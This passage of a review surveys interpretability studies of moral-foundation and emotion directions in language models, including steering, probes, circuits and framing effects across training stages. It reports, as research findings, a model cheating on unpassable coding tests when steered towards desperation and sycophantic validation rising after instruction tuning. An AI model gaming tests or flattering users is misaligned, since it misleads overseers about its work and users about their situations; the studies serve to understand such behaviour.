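$$h' = (3, 4, 9) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2,\ 5.6,\ 9),$$

which scores 7.0, as high as a typical care text. Whether the model's answer changes depends on what the rest of the network does with these numbers. Say that the verdict "wrong" becomes likelier as $w \cdot h$ grows, for some fixed list of weights $w$. Steering then changes this quantity by $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$. With $w = (1, 0, 0)$ the change is 1.2. With $w = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$ it is $2 \times (0.48 - 0.48) = 0$. The probe sorts the four texts perfectly in both cases, but in the second the verdict doesn't depend on what the probe reads. (The later layers of a real network do more than add up weighted numbers, but the same thing can happen in them.)

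### Moral foundations as directions

Yu and colleagues computed directions like this for the five original moral foundations in seven base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. They used 1,325 one-sentence vignettes of about a dozen words each. Psychologists had written the initial set, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote more in the same style, and human experts reviewed the results. The contrast texts described breaches of social convention.

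They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. These posts are a good test because they aren't written like the vignettes. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen post about, say, care scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the toy example has an AUC of 1 because every care text outscores every etiquette text. All 35 combinations of base model and foundation had an AUC above 0.55.

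That is a low threshold, and many combinations passed it only narrowly. The median across the base models was 0.611 for authority, the clearest foundation, and 0.562 for loyalty, the least clear. For authority, the typical gap between moral and non-moral posts was about 0.39 standard deviations. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, and the two kinds of post were equally common, a probe with that gap would sort 58 per cent of posts correctly. Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as "highly separable", which is too strong for results of this size.

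The figures also come from each direction's best layer, chosen only from layers where moral posts scored higher, as expected. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moral posts scored lower in a third of the layers, averaged across foundations. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes weak separations look somewhat stronger than they are. Still, 35 out of 35 is unlikely to be luck, and base models seem to carry some information about which moral concern a text raises.

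It is less clear what the directions respond to. The vignettes had similar lengths in every category. The five directions can't all be detecting negative language, because the loyalty vignettes were more positive than the convention ones, while the authority vignettes were more negative. But the directions may still be responding to vocabulary, which can differ greatly between texts with the same length and sentiment.

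Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions contain. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of tens of thousands or more. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction and had GPT-5.1 describe the web passages that activated each one. Some of the care features distinguish physical suffering from emotional distress, which looks like a real conceptual distinction. Other features look more like topics. One authority feature in an early layer of Qwen2.5 7B responds to mentions of government and national leaders, which can appear in a text where no one obeys or defies them. A sanctity feature in a base Llama model responds to Christian education for children.

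The steering tests used a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with statements about each foundation. Yu and colleagues pushed each model's activations along each direction at seven strengths, some of them negative, and calculated the model's rating from its probabilities. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's rating rose roughly in a straight line with the strength of the push, though here too they had picked the layer with the best response. Pushing along just the ten closest dictionary features had an even larger effect in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried.

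So the directions can influence what a model outputs on moral questions. However, a push towards care might make a model endorse any sentence about compassion without changing how it judges a quarrel like Dana and Mark's. The best evidence for a broader effect is that the pushes also changed answers about political views, in the direction psychologists would predict. Strengthening the "binding" foundations made the models describe themselves as more conservative.

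### One moral detector or several

Yu and colleagues see their five directions as support for moral foundations theory over theories that reduce all morality to harm. Separating moral posts from non-moral ones can't show this, because if a model had a single harm detector, all five directions might point along it and each would still separate the posts. The relevant evidence is the distance between the foundations. Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models, with gaps between 0.06 and 0.27 standard deviations, while sanctity is well separated from the other foundations in 12. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care.

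In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied the question more directly, using three small base models from the OLMo family. The texts were minimal pairs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 40 pairs for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic, which controls for topic better than comparing Reddit posts. Instead of subtracting averages, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation and used the probe's weights as the direction.

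The angle between two directions shows how much they have in common. Its cosine is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between the moral directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts that went through the same procedure. One simple way to picture this is to write each moral direction as

$$w_i = \sqrt{0.26}\; s + \sqrt{0.74}\; u_i,$$

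where $s$ is a part that all six share and the parts $u_i$ are at right angles to $s$ and to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine of exactly 0.26, and the shared part makes up about a quarter of each one's squared length. The models therefore seem to have something like a general moral signal as well as a separate one for each foundation.

It isn't clear what the shared signal is. It could be the template Gray and Schein propose, in which an agent harms a victim. It could also be emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the comparison with non-moral concepts doesn't rule this out.

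The samples were also small. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers in the smaller models and only 64 training texts, so it could have separated those texts perfectly even with random labels. Only the held-out texts test the probe, and there were just 16 of them per foundation. Reblitz-Richardson sensibly retrained the probes on resampled data to check how stable the directions were, but 32 pairs can't cover all the ways a person might betray someone, however they are resampled.

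Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the six directions by similarity. The groups did not match the theory's division into care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. A statistical test also found no evidence for this division, but the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the theory's split had fitted best, the result would have been $p = 1/10$.

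The most consistent pairing in these models was care with sanctity. That doesn't fit well with the results of Yu and colleagues, in which sanctity is usually far from everything else. Neither study found the theory's two groups, but they differ on what appears instead, so it is too early to say how language models in general arrange morality.

Another experiment used dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would take hours. Claude wrote 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. Probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94 per cent accuracy, and each dilemma's direction overlapped with the directions of its own two foundations 2.7 times as much as with those of a mismatched pair. Most of the dilemma direction lay outside both foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that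 the model represents "moral tension itself". That may be right, but the part outside both foundations could also reflect the vocabulary of hospitals and protocols, or noise from having so few examples.

### Are language models morally indifferent?

Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared the representations of 23 models with about 251,000 "moral vectors" they built from Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of human judgements about everyday conduct. They drew on prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around its central cases. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and hitting a child is probably a more typical case of cruelty than forgetting to water a neighbour's plants.

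The models failed to separate opposed moral categories or to distinguish typical from marginal cases within a category. Larger models and models with alignment training did no better. Li and colleagues call this moral indifference.

The findings disagree partly because of which distinctions the studies tested. Yu and colleagues separated texts about a foundation from texts without moral content, and Reblitz-Richardson separated moral sentences from neutral ones. Neither tested whether models represent kindness and cruelty as far apart. Kindness and cruelty both concern care, and people write about them in similar contexts, so a model could have a direction that identifies texts about care very well and still place a rescue close to a beating. Schröder and colleagues make a similar complaint, that language models have treated "good" and "bad" as nearly the same.

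A more basic difference is between finding one useful direction and looking at how the representations are arranged as a whole, which appears to be what Li and colleagues did. Suppose that activations vary in 1,000 independent ways, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that kind and cruel acts differ by 3 units in just one of them. A probe that has found this one is right 93 per cent of the time. But the average squared distance between two cruel acts is

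$$2 \times 1000 = 2000,$$

and between a cruel act and a kind one it is $2000 + 3^2 = 2009$. By overall similarity, cruel acts are hardly closer to each other than to kind acts. A probe would therefore show that the model represents the distinction, while a comparison of distances would find almost nothing. Clustering without labels would fail for the same reason.

| Study | Texts | Comparison | Result |
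|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | vignettes partly by GPT-5-mini, then Reddit posts | each foundation against non-moral text, along the best direction | separable in all 35 base cases, often weakly |
| Reblitz-Richardson | minimal pairs by Claude | angles between six directions | distinct, with a shared part |
| Li and colleagues | human judgements of everyday conduct | how models arrange opposed and typical cases | opposed categories not kept apart |

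"Indifference" seems the wrong word for this. GPT-4o-mini rated freeing the wrongfully convicted as very good and trapping stray cats as very bad. A network can't give different answers to two inputs unless its activations for them differ somewhere, so such a model must encode the distinction in some form, though the distinction may not be prominent.

The same group later softened its wording. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes human-like moral categories as "weakly preserved" in 23 models, and reports that models often failed to tell opposed categories apart. When the group trained models on 251,334 human annotations in the standard way, the models learned to give the intended judgements, but their internal categories hardly changed and they became more vulnerable to requests that disguise a harmful purpose.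 Training that rearranged the categories directly brought smaller gains on explicit judgements but made the models consistently harder to fool.

This fits the behavioural evidence quite well. A model that relies on a faint moral distinction could agree with people on familiar scenarios but miss a small edit that turns a rescue into a crime. It also suggests that asking whether a model represents care is too coarse, because a probe can detect a representation of care that anything relying on how the whole space is organised would miss.

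### Emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues built their 171 emotion directions from short stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. They averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and did most of their analysis at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The directions affect vocabulary; for example, the one for "sad" makes words like "grief", "tears" and "lonely" more likely. A simple detector of sad words might do the same, so tests that keep the words almost constant are more interesting.

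One prompt reads "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X varies from a safe dose to a life-threatening one. As the dose goes up, the activation just before the model's reply rises along "afraid" and falls along "calm".

In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. The two prompts differ by only one digit, in whether the user took 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers show no consistent difference in emotion between them. In later layers, activation along "terrified" is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is especially clear just before the reply.

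The user in this prompt expresses only relief and cheerfulness, so a program that labelled the emotion expressed would miss the danger. The activation is closer to what a sensible listener would feel. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model represents more than the emotion a text expresses, although the model may only be preparing to write a worried reply rather than estimating how anyone would react.

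The test rules out vocabulary as the explanation for the difference, but it doesn't examine narrative structure, because the order of events, point of view and people stay the same. The model needs the medical knowledge that 8,000 milligrams is dangerous.

Other experiments come closer to testing narrative structure. In one, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The next sentence, about throwing a big anniversary party, is the same in both versions, but the state of the marriage changes what the party means. Sonnet 4.5's early layers barely distinguish the two parties. In late layers, the difference in how strongly the model represents happiness persists through the identical words and becomes very pronounced just before the reply. By contrast, the models that Matlin and colleagues tested often missed suspense that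 depended on earlier events. Sonnet 4.5 is newer and much more capable than most of those models, so the contrast may reflect better models as well as a better way of measuring.

Sonnet 4.5 also represents which person feels which emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred back to the calm person as "her", the "calm" direction became active again in the later layers, while activity for the other person's emotion stayed low. The later layers also distinguished "feeling" an emotion from "not feeling" it, which the early layers represented in much the same way. A model would need abilities like these to keep Dana's grievance separate from Mark's. Deciding whose emotion is justified is a good deal harder than matching an emotion to a person.

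In conversations, the model uses nearly unrelated directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions. The directions for the other speaker also seem to contain something about how the current speaker might react to that person's feelings. This is a little like representing an audience, but the reader of a short story doesn't take turns speaking, so it is unclear what this would mean for fiction.

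The model's overall arrangement of emotions resembles the one psychologists find in people. The main axis of variation follows valence (how positive or negative an emotion is) and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of 45 emotion words. The next follows arousal, or intensity, and correlates at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because much simpler systems that represent words by which other words appear near them might well show the same pattern. Their caution is justified, since a model can represent "grief" as sad and "fury" as intense without any understanding of what makes a reader grieve.

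The researchers tried and failed to build a probe for the emotion a character has throughout a scene, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained it to choose between 15 emotions, and on held-out dialogues it was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But the natural documents that activated it most strongly contained little discernible emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which a model had written. A probe can score far above chance on new texts and still not measure what its name suggests, if those texts come from the same source as the training texts. When the researchers checked the main 171 directions in the same way, the natural passages that activated them most strongly did illustrate the right emotion.

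### Do the emotion directions affect choices?

To test whether these directions influence the model's behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities. The 64 activities included being trusted with something important and helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their results. Helping with the fraud scored 583, putting data into tables scored 1,374, and being trusted scored 2,465.

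Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would then win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

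These pushes were strong, half the typical size of the activation, so we would expect some disturbance of the model's choices. But disturbance alone wouldn't explain why, across 35 emotion directions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each direction had predicted preferences beforehand. The 35 results aren't fully independent, since many of the directions differ mainly in how pleasant they are. The experiment convincingly shows that a pleasant–unpleasant axis affects the model's choices, but it gives less evidence about what distinguishes emotions such as pride and bliss.

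Programming tasks whose tests could only be passed by cheating give better evidence that an emotion direction can change what a model does without affecting its vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model cheated more when steered towards "desperate" or away from "calm". Steering away from "calm" also filled its text with capital letters and outbursts. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. If the direction were only a store of desperate-sounding words, it is hard to see why it would change the decision to cheat without changing the wording.

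### Finding the parts that produce an emotional tone

A direction describes a pattern in the activations but not which parts of the network produce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for those parts in Llama 3.2 3B, a small instruction-tuned model. GPT-4o-mini wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, without using words that name emotions. Llama then responded to all 480 versions in each of six emotions, following instructions such as "Always reply in anger". The researchers subtracted the average activation across the six emotions from the activation for each response, which removed what the scenario contributed and left a direction for each emotion.

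The researchers next looked for the neurons and attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that push activations along these directions. Switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply reduced the score along the emotion's direction, and switching off as many as 128 made little further difference. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

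The result is less surprising than it looks. The researchers had ranked the neurons by how much they contributed to the score, then switched off the top ones and watched the score fall. What it does add is that the contributions are concentrated in a few neurons. A more independent test was to boost the selected components, with no instruction about emotion, and see what the model wrote:

| Method | Replies with the intended emotion |
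|---|---|
| Steering along the direction | 91.2% |
| Boosting the selected neurons and heads | 99.65% |

The difference between steering and boosting the circuit was largest for surprise, where steering worked 68 per cent of the time and boosting worked every time. The circuits for different emotions overlapped by an average of about 6 per cent in their neurons and 45 per cent in their attention heads.

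Wang and colleagues conclude that emotional expression is not "a surface artifact of lexical co-occurrence". Their experiment seems a poor test of that claim, because tone is a surface feature and GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies, was told to consider only whether the style matched the emotion. Its instructions were to focus on tone and attitude, not on whether the content was good or bad. The circuit also made the model sound angry about good outcomes, such as a successful brainstorming session, 98.75 per cent of the time. It therefore seems to control how angry the model sounds without reflecting an understanding of what makes people angry.

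The six versions of each prompt differed only in the emotion named in the instruction. The emotion directions were already perfectly distinguishable in the first layer, so they must have initially reflected that word. They change in the deeper layers and can later produce anger without any instruction. This shows that the model has reusable machinery for emotional writing, but that machinery need not include any knowledge of when an emotion is appropriate.

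The steering results also don't fully carry over to other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering worked more than 92 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5 per cent for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training caused the low rates. The same model could express anger and sadness well when told to, so the failure of one steering method doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept.

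### Emotion over the course of a story

Each of these directions describes a single moment, but a story moves people through a sequence of moments. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, followed Llama 3.1 8B through short stories one sentence at a time in *Meandering on Manifolds*, a 2026 post that accompanies a longer paper, *Stories in Space* (2026). After each sentence, the researchers asked the model to rate the surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear in the story so far from 0 to 10. Separately, without asking it anything, they recorded its activation at the last token of each sentence.

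They then fitted a curved surface, or manifold, to the activations. Similar emotions lie near each other on this surface, and the six basic emotions have roughly the same layout as in human ratings of valence and arousal. As a story proceeds, the activations trace a path across the surface. Goodfire reports that probes on these activations recover the model's ratings very accurately, so the ratings reflect information that is present even when the model isn't asked for them.

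This is in effect an emotional arc taken from a model's internal state. A model that carries context forward, as Sonnet 4.5 does with the anniversary party, could in principle produce a better arc than the word counts of Reagan and colleagues. Llama's activations agree with its ratings, but this doesn't show that its arc is better, because both could follow the cheerful and gloomy words. A story that uses cheerful words for worsening fortunes, or gloomy words for improving ones, would be more informative.

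Goodfire attributes the tracking to how models learn, since the right next word can depend on the whole arc of a story. Its example is the line from *The Empire Strikes Back* in which Darth Vader tells Luke Skywalker that he is Luke's father. The argument is reasonable, but the example is bad because people quote the line so often that a model could complete it from memory without following the plot.

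The ratings also concern the emotion "in the story", which could mean a character's or a reader's. Nobody read the stories and reported their own feelings. In the other studies, people labelled Reddit posts, rated single emotion words and judged everyday conduct, but none of these experiments compared a person's response to a text with a model's activations for the same text. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for surprise, using two stories. For sadness, sympathy or outrage, the evidence from inside models so far concerns which emotion a text contains or calls for, and any link to actual readers is an inference.

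Many of the texts also came from language models. If Claude tends to write grief with rain and empty chairs, those images become part of its direction for grief, and testing on more of Claude's stories won't expose the problem. The checks on natural documents and Reddit posts are therefore stronger evidence than the high accuracies on generated text, but the results look weakest there, at least for morality.

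### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In the toy model at the start, a direction sorted texts perfectly but had no effect on the verdict. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, in *Decoded but Unused*, report a real case involving moral framing. A probe could read from a base model's activations how a text framed an event, but this representation had no causal effect on the model's judgement. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the representation did affect the judgement, and the alignment between framing and judgement at the same layer was 8.4 times as large as in the base model. In the toy model's notation, the base model already had $v$, and instruction tuning changed $w \cdot v$.

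This weakens any argument that infers how a model judges from a successful probe alone. A base model may represent that Dana's version of the quarrel invites sympathy for her without this affecting whom it blames. Yu and colleagues did change base models' questionnaire answers by steering along the foundation directions, but this is compatible with the point because the properties are different and an artificial push can be much larger than anything a text produces. The effect of steering also varied greatly between models. For Mistral 7B it was about twenty times as large after instruction tuning as before, which resembles the pattern in Konrad and colleagues. For the four Qwen models it was two to four times smaller after tuning.

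## Whether the patterns come from pretraining or later training

If the difference that Konrad and colleagues found between a base model and its tuned version holds generally, pretraining teaches models to recognise sympathetic storytelling and later training makes them respond to it. But they compared only one pair of models, and the base model's lack of response has other possible explanations.

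### One event told three ways

Konrad and colleagues used 100 moral dilemmas, half from the Japanese series *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one dilemma, the servant Hodor dies holding a door shut while the people he serves escape. In the sympathetic version, he does not hesitate. In the condemning version, he doesn't understand what they are asking of him and could not have refused. The abstract version uses no names and describes a "non-consenting agent with diminished cognitive capacity".

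Two versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, read all the texts. The researchers then compared how strongly each version favoured "Yes" or "No" as its next word when judging whether the actions were justified. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits fixes the odds between the two words:

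$$s = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}), \qquad \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = e^{s}.$$

The effect of framing on a dilemma is $s$ for the sympathetic version minus $s$ for the condemning one.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of framing on $s$ | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version favoured "Yes" more | 51 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
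| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Cosine between framing and judgement directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

In the tuned model, $s$ averaged about 0.1 for sympathetic texts, −8 for abstract ones and −12 for condemning ones. At 0.1, "Yes" and "No" are almost equally likely, while at −12, "No" is about 160,000 times as likely as "Yes". A few extreme dilemmas raise the average effect, but the median effect of 6.83 still multiplies the odds by more than 900. In the base model, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

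The last row of the table compares the average difference in activations between sympathetic and condemning texts with the activation direction that favours "Yes" over "No". The claim that the cosine between them is 8.4 times as large after tuning comes from this row. That ratio isn't very informative, because the base model's cosine is close to zero, and two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The tuned model's cosine of 0.31 is clearly more than chance.

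The researchers used a patching test to check whether the tuned model uses the framing information. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 while the model read one version of a dilemma, then wrote it over the same activation while the model read another version. Transplanting the activation from condemning to sympathetic texts moved the score 88.5 per cent of the way from the sympathetic texts' score to the condemning texts' score. In the other direction, the transplant closed 52.1 per cent of the gap. They also replaced the output of ten selected attention heads with its average, which cut the framing effect from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads made almost no difference.

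This is good evidence that the tuned model's verdict depends on the framing information. The patching measure provides little evidence about the base model, because it divides by a very small gap. The claim that framing has no causal effect in the base model therefore rests mainly on the +0.04.

The paper's title credits instruction tuning, but Google's tuned model has also had preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found a set of directions that 13 open models use to endorse different moral systems. This set could already be recovered from base models, and it changed during instruction tuning rather than preference training. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that later training adjusts patterns formed in pretraining. The pattern of moral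 effects across attention heads correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between base and tuned versions in six of seven models, although the base model's top head stayed among the top ten in only four.

Konrad and colleagues found a framing effect in all ten tuned models they tested, ranging from +3.60 to +17.75, but they tested only one base model.

### Whether the base model was answering at all

After a dilemma and a question, a base model might continue with another question, a list of options or the rest of a worksheet. There is a logit gap between "Yes" and "No" even if each has a one-in-a-million chance of coming next, in which case the gap may reflect almost nothing about the dilemma. The most serious doubt about Konrad and colleagues' result is that they report no check on how much probability the base model gave to the two words together.

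Other papers have taken precautions against this problem. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) counted a model as engaging with a question only if the answer options had at least half of the total probability. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that base models do poorly on rating scales, so it used only their activations.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) show that direct questions can greatly understate how well base models judge moral claims. They asked base models whether everyday moral claims were true or false, and Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance. They then used a method that needs no human labels. It starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them, favouring labels that the model can predict from all the others and that don't contradict each other. With this method, all four base models reached at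 least 81 per cent accuracy on the same claims. On a second set of everyday scenarios, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent for Llama and from 67 to 96 per cent for Mistral 7B.

These scenarios, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, are short and mostly one-sided, so the experiment doesn't test sensitivity to framing. But it does show that a base model can have usable moral judgement that a single bare question doesn't bring out.

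Base models also respond to context when the format makes an answer natural. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model moved towards the option named, and moved further when the speaker was a professor than when the speaker was a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this came from mentioning a letter at all, since "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's statement. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can get meaningful answers from base models of about this size.

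One point in favour of Konrad and colleagues' reading is that later training makes models more decisive in general, which would enlarge any effect measured in logits, but not by enough to explain the result. Yao and colleagues found that later training multiplied a model's lead for its preferred answer by between two and twenty, and even a twentyfold increase would raise 0.04 to only 0.8.

Konrad and colleagues also compared the framing direction with eight more pairs of evaluative words, including "good" and "bad". In the base model, it was hardly more aligned with these than with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". But they took the framing direction from the same position after the same question, so this check has the same weakness as the original one. A fairer test would first show the base model a few unrelated dilemmas with "Yes" or "No" answers.

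### What differed between the versions

For ten dilemmas, Konrad and colleagues kept length, register and emotional vocabulary the same across the versions. The tuned model's shift was still +10.78, and all ten dilemmas moved in the expected direction. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since ten coin tosses would all land the expected way only about once in a thousand tries. The bigger limitation is that ten texts cover few of the ways wording can convey sympathy. Konrad and colleagues say the test rules out length and register as explanations, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small test.

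A second control replaced the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, so that a character called Willy Tybur became "Diplomat W". The effect was +6.19, compared with +8.96 for the same dilemmas with the original names. Part of the original effect may therefore come from the model recognising famous characters. But the replacements made some texts clumsy, for instance by turning "titans" into "biological war machines", which could also have weakened the effect.

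For both controls, the shift is reported only for the tuned model, so they don't show what the probe detected in the base model. There, the probe was at least 85 per cent accurate at every layer, even the earliest. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, early layers barely distinguished between different meanings when the wording was nearly the same, so the probe's accuracy at early layers suggests that it could rely on vocabulary or pronouns. An earlier version of the project, *Shingeki no Features*, reports a lower peak accuracy of 80 per cent in Gemma 3 4B after controlling for writing style, which is still well above chance.

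The versions also differ in their facts. In one *Attack on Titan* dilemma, the sympathetic narrator is a man about to kill most of humanity, who explains that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. The condemning narrator is a refugee boy whom he kills. In the Hodor dilemma, the sympathetic version is mainly about Hodor's own actions, while the condemning version is about the actions of the people who used him. Someone could consistently answer "Yes" to the sympathetic version and "No" to the condemning one. The 12.18 logits therefore reflect new information as well as wording and structure, and sometimes a change in whose actions the question is about.

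The exceptions are more informative about structure. Of the 17 dilemmas that moved the "wrong" way, 15 had a wrongdoer tell the sympathetic version in the first person. The average effect was +15.22 without these 15 and +12.18 with them, so the 15 must have averaged about −5. On average, then, the effect was reversed in these cases, although Konrad and colleagues describe it as suppressed. A killer's account of his reasons and his grief contains many sympathetic words, so a model that only counted them should have favoured him. The models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study similarly tended to shift their judgments against narrators who justified themselves.

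### Readers' approval in the training text

If a better test showed that base models respond to framing, that would count against preference training as the source. People's approval could still have played a part, because it also affects which texts reach the training data. Writers revise a scene until it works, publishers reject most manuscripts, and readers share what amused or upset them.

Developers sometimes add their own filter. To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) of at least three.

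The effect of such a filter closely resembles preference training. Let $q(x)$ be how often people write a text $x$, and $s(x)$ the chance that it passes the filter. The share of $x$ in the training data is then

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\,s(x).$$

Preference training ideally produces a model $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. Vote-filtered text has a distribution proportional to $q\,s$, where $q$ is the distribution of everything people write and $s$ is the probability that a text passes the filter. The two formulas are the same when $\pi_0 = q$ and $r = \beta \log s$. A model that perfectly predicts vote-filtered text therefore matches one that learned from everything and was then ideally trained with a reward for text that voters like. If moving essays are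 one per cent of what people write and are four times as likely as other text to pass the filter, they make up about four per cent of the training data.

This selection is cruder than a human rating of a reply. A score of three counts as much as a score of three thousand, and voters also reward jokes and useful instructions. Developers usually delete duplicates too, which removes much of the advantage that widely shared text would have. After that, a tweet that gets 12 per cent more retweets doesn't appear 12 per cent more often in the training data.

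This learning is implicit in the sense that nobody specified pity or blame and the training objective doesn't measure readers' reactions. But it isn't independent of human approval, because readers' reactions helped determine which examples the model learned from. The approval explanation therefore predicts little or nothing in a base model only if "approval" means ratings collected in later training.

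There is little evidence on how much this selection matters for emotional appeal, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide some for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they took the direction in a model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's stated opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly samples of training text activated it. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families, and practically none of it was among the highest-scoring text. This is not very surprising, since a web page usually has no user to flatter. The Stanford Human Preferences data, which comes from Reddit discussions and their votes, also scored below both the instruction data and the preference data, so Reddit voters don't seem to reward flattery much.

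### What raters and reward models favour

People who rate chatbot answers seem to favour agreement, though not strongly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. Its own analysis of three sets of ratings found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

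Evidence about emotional tone is weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which preferred answers expressed slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger, but most answers of both kinds were neutral or positive. If Dana wrote to a chatbot about Mark's promotion, ratings like these would slightly favour a kind reply, but they wouldn't measure whether the reply showed an understanding of her complaint.

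A reward model trained on such ratings can have its own biases. The models tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) scored structured answers higher 89.5 per cent of the time and longer ones higher 60.1 per cent of the time. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models may also give higher scores to the style of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. These biases concern surface features, so a model that learns to match them could become more appealing without learning anything about grief or betrayal.

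Reward models also inherit preferences from pretraining, because developers build them from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

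The difference appeared on more than one question. Reward models built on Gemma gave higher rankings to words about relationships, care, loyalty and sanctity, while those built on Llama gave higher rankings to words about achievement, authority and fairness. The base versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way on relationships and achievement, before any training on ratings. One-word answers are very different from stories, but the result makes it harder to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. When a reward model gives compassionate replies higher scores, part of that pattern may come from the raters and part from the pretraining text.

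### Flattery at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues also tested three open models after each stage of training. Of their three benchmarks, the one closest to emotional appeal covers requests for advice and personal conflicts from Reddit. It measures how often replies validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
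|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy had occurred by the end of instruction tuning, and emotional validation rose sharply at that stage in all three model families. The base models already commonly accepted questionable premises. Across the three benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

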